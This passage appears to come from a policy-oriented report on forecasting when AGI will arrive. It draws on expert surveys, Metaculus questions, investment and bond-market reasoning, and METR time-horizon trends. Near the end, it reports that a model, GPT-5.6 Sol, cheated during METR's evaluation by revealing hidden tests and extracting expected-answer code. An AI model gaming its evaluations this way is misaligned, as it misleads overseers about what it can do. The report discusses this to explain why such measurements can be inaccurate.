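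According to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's launch post, the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Twenty of the industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The panel also had 60 superforecasters, whom the institute chose for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the American public. The superforecasters earned their reputation on geopolitical questions, most of which come due within months or a few years, so their record is little evidence of how well they can forecast dates decades away. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that panellists spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first surveys.

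The institute found no sign in the forecasts that economists are more sceptical about AI progress than people in the industry, despite their reputation for it. Of its 408 comparisons between expert groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, about as many as chance would produce. Twenty employees of leading companies are too few to settle the matter, but nothing in the results suggests that working near the frontier is enough to make someone share the chief executives' timelines.

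A fixed panel also makes changes of mind easier to interpret. In the first and eighth waves, the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both waves, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the same people answered both times, the rise can't be due to a change in who replied, which is always a possible explanation when AI Impacts draws a new sample.

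### The panel's date for AGI

The eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included a question on AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
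- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

This standard is easier to meet than HLMI because it leaves out physical work and lets the machine cost more than a person. It is also harder in one way, because a system that exists only inside a laboratory doesn't count. This exclusion suits planners in importing countries, although a system on sale in California may not be on sale in Nairobi. A footnote to the same post instead defines AGI as a system that beats the best humans at the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Anyone quoting the panel's date should use the definition in the question.

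Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it does. The median expert put the probability at 80% and the year at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, but a slightly earlier year, 2047.

The median of 2050 assumes that the panel will eventually agree, so each probability has to be multiplied by 0.8 to account for the chance that it never does. A newspaper would probably leave out this condition and report that "experts expect AGI by 2050".

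| By the end of | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the middle column reaches 62.5%, which is halfway between its values for 2050 and 2065. If the column rises steadily between those years, the overall median is about 2057 or 2058. For superforecasters, the overall chance by 2047 is about 40%.

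These results are approximate, because the expert with the median probability and the expert with the median year may be different people. For example, one imaginary panellist might give AGI a 95% chance of ever arriving and, if it does, a 90% chance of arriving by 2050, while a second gives 80% and 20%, and a third 30% and 50%. Multiplying the medians, 80% and 50%, gives 40%. But the panellists' own overall chances of AGI by 2050 are about 86%, 16% and 15%, so their median is 16%. The gap is probably smaller for the real answers, but only the institute has the individual replies needed to calculate the true figure.

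The question is also about when most panellists will agree that AGI exists, which may be some time after the technology arrives. When OpenAI announced "the AGI era" in September 2026, specialists disputed it within days, and it could take years for a majority of several hundred panellists to agree.

### A vote share reported as a probability

The panel's most quoted early result had a flaw unrelated to AI. The institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress. This came from the first wave, in which the institute described three versions of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid version, AI outdoes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks.

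Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, pointed out that the survey asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality, not how likely each scenario was. The 23% for rapid progress is therefore an expected vote share, not a probability. Similarly, a forecast that a party will win 55% of the vote doesn't give it a 55% chance of winning the election.

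Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that asking people to predict a later verdict by their peers is an established method. It lets the institute reward accuracy on questions that no public record will settle. This defence works if the panel is sure to be unanimous, because a 23% chance of a 100% vote averages out at 23%. But unanimity is unlikely. Murphy mentioned that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already come true, whereas Bouchard thought it described something close to AGI. A forecaster who is certain that progress will be moderate could still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid.

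By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected its report and launch post. Both now state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. The 2026 AGI question also depends on what panellists will think, but it asks for the probability that a majority will agree, so its 80%, unlike the 23%, is a probability.

The correction doesn't address Bouchard's other complaint, that even the slow scenario has AI doing about half of all day-long freelance software jobs and no option describes stagnation. Murphy answered that "best matching" covers slower worlds too. That is true, but a list whose slowest scenario is already ambitious may still raise people's expectations. An earlier study by the institute shows that such cues can have a large effect. When it asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median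 answer was 5%. When it asked for odds and gave examples such as being struck by lightning, the median was one in 15 million. Murphy objected that very small probabilities are a special case, and nobody should expect a distortion of that size in AGI dates. The institute could measure the effect by giving half the panel a list that includes stagnation.

### What economists expect AGI to do

Between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026, a team that included several of the panel's designers surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public, according to a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute (2026). The team used similar scenarios for 2030, but this time asked directly how likely each one was.

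*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average economist gave moderate or rapid AI progress a 61.4% chance. Yet the economists' median forecast for American economic growth was 2.5% a year, slightly above the 2.0% that official and private forecasters typically expect over the medium run. To explain the modest figure, they cited slow adoption, ageing populations and the history of earlier technologies.

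The economists also forecast what would happen in the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. That is close to AGI on most definitions and far earlier than LEAP's median. Even in that scenario, they expected growth of 3.5% a year. They expected 55% of American adults to be working or looking for work by 2050, down from 62%, and attributed about half of the fall to AI. An extra percentage point of growth over twenty years makes an economy about a fifth larger. That would be a large gain, but far less than the upheaval some company leaders describe.

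Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about the long run mostly because they have different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they differ on how soon it would arrive. So even if Canada's finance department knew when AGI would arrive, it would still lack most of what it needs to forecast revenue. It would also have to adjust the survey's forecasts, which are for the United States, where most of the companies selling frontier AI pay their staff and shareholders. Karger and colleagues cite work by Korinek and Stiglitz, who argue that AI concentrates profits in the richest economies and makes it harder for poorer countries to grow quickly the way they did in the twentieth century. The outlook for Bangladesh could therefore worsen even if the American economy grew by 3.5%.

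### Who answered, and when

People who choose to forecast AI for fun give much earlier dates than either group of experts. In an open online survey for 2025, participants gave a median of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Their forecasts of that year's benchmark scores were about right, so self-selected forecasters aren't necessarily bad ones. But when an official quotes 2030 from one survey and 2047 from another, the difference mostly reflects who answered.

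The age of the answers is a simpler problem, and easier to overlook. The researchers whose answers produced the 2047 date replied in October 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old. The results came out as a preprint in January 2024 and in a journal in October 2025, so a briefing note can cite "a 2025 study" for opinions that were already two years old. In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still had no later large survey to use. The economists' answers were published within weeks of the last reply, but the first reply had arrived almost five months earlier, and people who answered in October had seen different AI models from those who answered in February. Even LEAP's forecasts can quickly become outdated. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that LEAP's experts expected the best score on a hard programming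 test to be 14% in 2026, and that a model reached 33% soon after that survey wave closed.

Governments could cheaply get more recent and more local answers by running their own surveys. A ministry in Nairobi or Seoul could put the AI Impacts questions to about a hundred of its own country's researchers and employers every six months, randomly assigning each person one of the two forms. The resulting dates would be no more reliable than anyone else's, but the ministry would see how much the wording affected them. It could also add questions that the American surveys leave out, such as when a local hospital or bank could buy the system and what would stop them from using it.

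## Forecasting platforms, investment and market prices

People can update their forecasts on Metaculus at any time, whereas a survey starts to go out of date when it closes. Anyone can join the website, and its users compete mostly for points. For each question, Metaculus publishes a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Extreme answers affect a median less than they affect the average that AI Impacts uses. But the weighting means a small group of active users can move the date on the main AGI question, even if most of the 1,900 people who have answered it don't update their forecasts.

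### Two questions, eight conditions

Metaculus has two main AGI questions. Each is about when somebody will devise, test and publicly announce a system that meets four conditions. The conditions are easier to meet in the question about "weakly general" AI than in the other, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020).

| Type of test | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
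| Conversation | Pass for human in a typed chat, to the standard of the Loebner silver prize for chatbots | Reliably pass for human for two hours, with text, images and audio, against judges who try to expose it |
| Language and knowledge | Score 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | Average 90% on multiple-choice exams in dozens of subjects, with at least 75% in each |
| Mathematics or programming | Match the top quarter of students on the SAT mathematics paper, reading from pictures of the pages | Solve 90% of a set of job-interview programming problems at the first attempt |
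| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Control a robot that assembles a detailed model car from written instructions |

A single system has to meet all four conditions, and The Decoder notes that for the weak question it must also be able to explain how it works. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four weak conditions as met, with only the video game left. But he credited them to three different systems: the conversation to GPT-4.5, the pronoun puzzles to GPT-3 and the mathematics to GPT-4. A newer model could probably pass all three tests. Somebody would still have to run the game trial on the same model and within the time limit, and AI companies have little reason to test their models on a game from 1984.

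Neither question had closed by the autumn of 2026. The two written tests in the general AI question are several years old and easy for the best current models, so the long conversation and the model car are probably keeping it open. Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, has a copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which can close in three ways: a public demonstration, a credible statement by the developers that their system meets the conditions, or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts. OpenAI has not made such a statement, which would have to cover the model car. According to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Greg Brockman believed AGI had arrived but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

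Conditions that outsiders can check tend to be narrow. An examiner can verify a test score in an afternoon, but showing that a system does most jobs as well as people would take long trials in many workplaces. Developers can also train a system for a published test without making it much better at anything else. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, users gave a 76% chance that the system that closes the general question won't deserve to be called AGI. Only a handful of people had traded, so the percentage means little, but the worry is reasonable. The model car is the exception, since an AI could do every office job and still fail to build it.

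### Out to 2033 and back

In 2020, the median forecast was that general AI was about fifty years away, according to 80,000 Hours. By early 2025, the median was April 2030. It then moved to 2033, stayed there until the middle of 2026, and returned to almost the same day in April 2030.

| Date of reading | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2050 | About 50 years away |
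| 2023 | January 2026 | |
| Early 2025 | | 4 April 2030 |
| October 2025 | August 2027 | October 2033 |
| February 2026 | | 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| By October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |
| After 10 November 2026 | | 15 April 2030 |

A ministry that rescheduled its plans with every change in the median would have delayed them by three years and then reversed the delay. The range around the median was steadier. In early 2025, the middle half of Metaculus users' probability lay between October 2026 and April 2038, a range that contains every later median in the table. The 2023 median for weakly general AI has already passed, but that isn't a serious failure because an event should come later than a good median about half the time.

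Forecasters who use the same definition of AGI can still disagree about when it will arrive. 80,000 Hours describes a 2022 exercise in which 33 superforecasters used Metaculus's definition of general AI and gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters who follow AI closely, gave it about a 28% chance of arriving by 2030. ChatGPT's release between the two exercises probably explains part of the gap. The rest may come from who took part, and Metaculus users also seem unusually interested in AI.

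### Points that arrive too late

Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. This rule is "proper", meaning that people get their best expected score by entering what they really believe. Some other sites have used worse rules. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that the rule on Good Judgment Open, whose best users can become superforecasters, sometimes rewards people for entering a much higher probability than they believe.

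Even a proper scoring rule can score a forecast only once the question resolves, and the general AI question can stay open until 24 December 2199. Suppose a forecaster gives general AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2035 and cares only about points won before then. They will be scored by then only if the AI has arrived, so their best strategy is to put nearly all their probability before 2035. The median they believe is after 2035, but the one they enter might be 2031. This incentive favours early dates, though nobody knows how many users think this way.

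The long wait also gives people little reason to keep their forecasts up to date. Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the lifetime of the question, according to its *Scores FAQ*. If this question, which opened in August 2020, closes in August 2030, a forecast that stands for one month will count for less than 1% of the total.

### What the spending implies

Companies that build data centres have far more at stake than forecasters who compete for points. Sarma and colleagues count capital investment among the useful inputs to a forecast because it reflects informed bets by people with something to lose. In early 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend more than $600 billion that year on buildings and equipment, much of it for AI.

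It is hard to infer a date for AGI from that sum. If the equipment lasts five years, $600 billion of it has to earn at least $120 billion a year to cover its purchase price, plus enough to pay for electricity, staff and interest. Software that falls well short of AGI could earn that much if enough businesses paid for it. The spending does show that the companies expect a very large market within a few years.

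Companies may also invest in computing power because they fear a rival. Suppose a company with a business worth $1 trillion sees a 15% chance of AGI within five years, and expects to lose the whole business if AGI arrives and only its competitor has enough computing power. It should then be willing to spend up to $150 billion to protect itself. Its competitor makes the same calculation, and both build. An official in Ottawa who sees the two companies spending $150 billion each might conclude that both expect AGI by 2031, although each puts the chance at only 15%.

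The kinds of assets the companies buy are better evidence of their expectations than the amount they spend. Buying chips is a bet on the next few years, while paying for a new power station is a bet on decades of demand. That second bet is somewhat hedged, because the company could perhaps sell the electricity to someone else if the AI business disappoints.

### Why AGI should raise interest rates

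Bond markets offer a less direct test, and the people who trade in them mostly don't work for AI companies. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from how people choose between spending now and saving. If people expect to be much richer in 2045, an extra dollar then will be worth less to them than a dollar today, so they save less and borrow more. Lenders become scarcer, and interest rates after inflation ("real" rates) have to rise. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save, because they won't be around to spend the money. Hope and fear therefore push real rates in the same direction. In a simple version of the standard theory,

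r ≈ ρ + γg + h

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* measures people's impatience, *g* is the consumption growth they expect, and *h* is the yearly chance of extinction. The number *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. With *γ* = 1, impatience of 1%, growth of 2% and no chance of extinction, the rate is 3%. A 2% yearly chance of extinction would raise it to 5%.

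The 35 Metaculus users who forecast world economic growth five years after AGI gave a median of 7.4% a year, which the formula converts to an interest rate of 8.4%. If investors were sure that AGI would arrive in 2030 and bring that growth immediately, a thirty-year bond bought in 2026 would pay about 7.7% a year, the average of about four years at 3% and twenty-six at 8.4%. Thirty-year US government bonds that protect against inflation paid about 2.5% in 2025. In an earlier version of their argument, Chow and colleagues concluded from similarly low rates that either AI is unlikely to transform the economy in the next 30 to 50 years or investors are badly wrong about it.

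The theory does not fit what happened after major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024, when long-term yields on American government bonds fell on average. Under the formula, this means that investors came to expect slower growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely, which would be a strange reaction to better AI. But there were few releases, and investors may have expected them or reacted to other news in the same weeks. People who fear that AI will take their jobs may also save more, which pushes rates down.

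Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises a different objection. It argues that economic growth can mean more of what people already buy, or new goods that nobody can buy today. Someone who expects a drug in 2040 that adds ten healthy years to their life has a good reason to save for it, however rich they expect to be. If AGI mostly brings new goods, interest rates could fall as it approaches.

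Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, also finds higher interest rates, but for a different reason. In this model, wealthier households will control more of the future AI labour, so households compete to build up wealth beforehand. They save more, whereas in Chow and colleagues' model they save less. But they want to own capital, so they lend only at high interest rates. One-year rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. Actual rates are far lower, so most investors are evidently not behaving as the model's households do.

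The argument's biggest weakness as a guide to AGI dates is its assumption about growth. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expected even very rapid AI progress to add only about one percentage point to American growth. In the formula, that raises the interest rate by about one point, a change that government borrowing or an ageing population could easily cause or hide. Low rates are therefore decent evidence that investors don't expect explosive growth soon, but much weaker evidence against AI doing most office work by 2032 while the economy grows at nearly its usual speed.

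Finance ministries can use the argument whether or not it helps predict when AGI will arrive. Maresca points out that a change in beliefs about AI could raise interest rates well before any breakthrough. Kenya, which has to refinance debts in dollars, would then pay more to borrow because investors in New York had changed their minds, even if they later turned out to be wrong. Borrowing for longer at fixed rates protects against this and against other causes of rising rates.

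### The autumn 2026 sell-off

Share prices, which get more attention than bonds, fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. The Nasdaq Composite, which includes many technology companies, dropped 5.5% on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) attributes the fall in technology stocks to investors' worries about how companies would finance their AI spending, what it would earn, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres. Only the possible construction slowdown has much to do with how soon AGI arrives, so the fall doesn't show that investors had pushed back their dates for AGI.

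A share is a claim on one company's profits, so its price is only an indirect signal of when investors expect AGI. AGI could arrive in 2029 and still earn its developers little money if several sold similar systems and competition drove prices down. Shares could also rise for years because companies sold useful products that never became AGI. That autumn, the median Metaculus forecast for general AI moved to an earlier date while the shares were falling.

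### Forecasts that move the date

Falling share prices could delay AGI, because companies that find it harder to raise money would build fewer data centres. The Metaculus page for the general AI question lists both a bursting bubble and "The Act of forecasting changes the forecast itself" among the factors that could affect the date.

Moore's law is the best-known example of a forecast that helped to bring about what it predicted. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and predicted that this would continue for ten years. In 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years. Chip makers came to treat the forecast as a timetable. A company that planned for slower progress could expect its competitors to overtake it, and from the 1990s the industry published shared roadmaps of the machines and materials it would need from suppliers,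 and when. The doubling continued for decades partly because so many companies planned around it.

AGI forecasts could work in a similar way by attracting money and researchers. They are less useful as timetables, because suppliers could aim for the number in Moore's forecast, but a chip maker can't tell from "AGI by 2030" what to build. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. If governments restricted large training runs because a forecast of AGI by 2029 alarmed them, AGI would probably come later, and the forecast would look wrong even if it had been right about the technology.

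This feedback makes it easy to count the same opinion several times. Metaculus lists a November 2026 update by the AI Futures Project among the factors on its general AI page, so that group's forecast can influence the Metaculus median. Investment figures can also repeat an existing forecast. If a fund in Abu Dhabi pays for American data centres because it expects AGI by 2030, its spending is added to total AI investment, and an official in Delhi may then treat that total as independent evidence that AGI will arrive by 2030.

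## Extending measured trends in AI capability

Test results are at least based on something an AI system did, whereas forecasts and investments can echo one another. The most quoted results in arguments about AGI come from METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI systems. Its best-known chart plots the length of software task that each new model can complete, which has risen steeply since 2019. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers and businesspeople sharing the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace much of the world's office staff. Officials outside the United States and China who want to use the trend to predict when AGI will arrive first need to know what METR measured.

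### How METR times a task

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, a kind of average that one very slow attempt can't distort much. An AI agent then attempts the same task six times, and software scores the results.

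Next, METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length. In simplified form,

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(h/t)))

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs for the task, *h* is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and *b* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because the curve uses the logarithm of length, doubling a task from one hour to two lowers the agent's odds of success by the same factor as doubling it from ten hours to twenty. With *h* = 10 hours and *b* = 0.6, the agent has a 65% chance of success at five hours, 50% at ten and 35% at twenty. Its chance is 80% at about two hours, so METR would report a 50% time horizon of ten hours and an 80% time horizon of about two.

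Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR's accompanying announcement, also titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), explains that task length is a sensible gauge of difficulty because agents seemed to fail more from trouble stringing many steps together than from lacking the skill for any one step.

A ten-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people ten hours. Agents are usually several times faster at the tasks they complete. A 50% horizon is also an average, and success can vary widely between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A software firm in Hanoi that worked out which of its own tasks an agent always completes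 could hand those over long before the average success rate on tasks of that length reached 80%.

METR times people who are new to each task, and compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who already knew the company's code would be faster, so a two-hour test task may correspond to much less than two hours of an experienced employee's work.

### A doubling time that keeps changing

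Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR enlarged its test from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives the results for both sets of tasks.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
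| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run figures match partly because METR reused its old results for the earliest models. Recent progress is faster than the long-run rate on both sets of tasks. But changing the tasks shortened the estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 by about a month, without any change in the AI models.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements again, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The doubling time on METR's original chart was seven months, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI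 Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives it as four, so a reader who compares the two articles would wrongly conclude that the pace has hardly changed.

Some of the speed-up may come from using human time to measure task difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them thirty. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed this easier range between GPT-4, whose horizon METR puts at under four minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about an hour. A doubling time fitted to models since 2023 includes that range and may exaggerate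 how fast AI was improving. This effect can't explain the whole acceleration, because the horizon kept doubling quickly after the best models had passed the easier range.

METR's estimates of how long tasks take people are another weak point, because METR uses only successful attempts and treats their average as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, dropped those assumptions and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves changed much more. Accounting for failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent timing error as large as the differences between individual people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, since the times for long tasks would then be too short compared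 with the rest. Only METR has the data to check this.

### Past the end of the test

Measuring a horizon requires tasks that the model fails. Even the larger January set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and relied on estimates for the other 26. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called for longer tasks, and since May METR has warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set.

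The problem had become serious by March, as Cotra (2026) shows in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, which is more than a year of progress if each doubling takes four months and about two years if each takes seven. Cotra, who now works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally.

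The November set includes longer tasks, but Faisal reports that most of its human completion times are estimates too. METR could pay people to spend several weeks on each task, but it would need dozens of them for every task length, and a new generation of models would probably be out before they finished.

### From three hours to a working month

Once there is a current horizon, a target and a doubling time, the extrapolation is simple:

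months to wait = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

By May 2026, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. A horizon of one working month, about 167 hours (a 2,000-hour year divided by twelve), is 54 times longer, or about 5.75 doublings. The horizon would reach that length in 40 months, in September 2029, if it doubled every seven months, or in 23 months, in April 2028, if it doubled every four. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a later version of the original paper, used the same method to estimate that AI would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years, if the results carried over to real work.

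The newest measurement gives an earlier date. Faisal doesn't state the success rate for Astra's time horizon of one working week, but METR's headline figures are for 50%. If that week is 40 hours, a horizon of one working month is only about two doublings from September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra.

| Starting point | Doublings to 167 hours | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
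|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 80% success: 3.1 hours in May 2026 | 5.75 | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| METR's tasks, 50% success: 40 hours in September 2026 | 2.1 | May 2027 | November 2027 |
| METR's tasks, 80% success: 8 hours in September 2026 (assumed) | 4.4 | March 2028 | April 2029 |
| OpenAI's own work, 80% success: 16 minutes in October 2026 | 9.3 | November 2029 | March 2032 |

The third row assumes that Astra's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, as in the example curve. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% then delays the date by ten months at the faster rate and by seventeen at the slower one. Using METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months would make the dates in the four-month column at most four months earlier. A hospital or a tax office would often need a success rate of something like 99%, but METR doesn't report a horizon for that rate. Measuring one would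 require many more tasks, and a few with incorrect scoring would ruin the result because no model can pass them.

Changing the type of task makes an even bigger difference. The last row comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which uses data OpenAI and Google published about the work their employees give to AI. According to Faisal's summary, the 80% horizon on that work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Naam calculates that estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict, so both dates in the last row may be too early.

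Naam's comparison has two weaknesses. METR hadn't measured all the models, so the comparison relies on horizons converted from scores on a different index. OpenAI staff may also give AI tasks that are impossible or badly described, and nobody has checked how often a skilled person would complete the same tasks. Naam answers both objections in an addendum. The gap is also large at lower success rates. In October, the agents completed 46% of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks without help, which suggests a 50% horizon of roughly two hours on the company's own work, compared with a week on METR's tasks.

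### Tidy tests and paid work

METR expected such a gap. Its tasks are self-contained and have answers that software can check, while most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. It also found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In other fields, METR has measured similar growth from very different starting levels, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. If the horizon for some kind of work is a hundred times shorter, it is 6.6 doublings behind, a delay of over two years at the fast rate and nearly four at the slow one.

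Checkable answers also help AI companies train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. This is easiest when a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress has sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, and warns that other abilities may not have sped up as much. A model can also lead in one of these two fields but not the other. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics on Epoch AI's index of capabilities but scored 164 in software engineering, behind the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

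The November update included a few tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America adds that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. That is progress, but a handful of tasks and two verbal ratings aren't enough to estimate a doubling time.

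*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) comes closer to paid work. It measures how often judges find AI agents' work on real freelance projects at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). As evidence that AI couldn't do real jobs, the 2025 score was badly out of date within about a year.

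In the same Anthropic table, Astra scores about 21%, which means it fell short of the professional on almost four in five freelance projects. Yet it can do a week-long software task and has nearly perfect scores on several hard tests. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, the test of job tasks on which GPT-5.2 had matched experts.

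The index is hard to extend reliably. If the score kept multiplying at the same rate, it would pass 100%, the maximum possible, in about March 2027. A straight line would reach 100% in July 2028, but the remaining projects are presumably harder, so progress may slow. The index also measures performance on freelance projects, which come with a written brief and end when the client has the files. An agency in Manila that sells such projects should take the jump to 41.3% very seriously, but the result is less informative for a Philippine bank, whose staff spend much of the day dealing with customers and colleagues.

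### Tests that wear out

Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best models score close to the maximum. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. The next model can gain at most two points on the first and none on the second, so a chart of either will go flat however much AI improves. Forecasters then switch to a harder test, where scores start low and climb steeply again. Both the flat stretch and the climb are poor measures of how fast AI is improving. Time horizons have the advantage of no maximum, but METR still has to keep finding longer tasks.

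Sarma and colleagues also report evidence that training data contains material from widely used tests. A model trained on a test's questions and answers can score well by reproducing memorized answers. If each new model's training data includes more of the test than the last one's, scores will rise even without any improvement in ability. METR keeps some of its tasks private to prevent this.

Models can also cheat during the test. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. The model used its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests in one task and extracted source code describing the expected answer in another. Its measured horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts. METR also disclosed that OpenAI had to approve the post, which matters to any foreign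 regulator that treats such evaluations as fully independent.

### Money, chips and electricity

A trend in test scores continues only while its causes do, and one of the main causes is rapid growth in the compute that companies use to train and run AI. Sarma and colleagues consider compute trends useful for forecasting because they follow from the economics of hardware. Those economics also limit the growth. If the $600 billion that four American technology companies planned to spend in 2026 doubled every year, it would reach $9.6 trillion in 2030, close to a third of what the American economy now produces in a year. Chip factories, power stations and transmission lines also take years to build, so extra money can't speed them up much. Better algorithms could make up for part of a slowdown in compute, but nobody knows how much.

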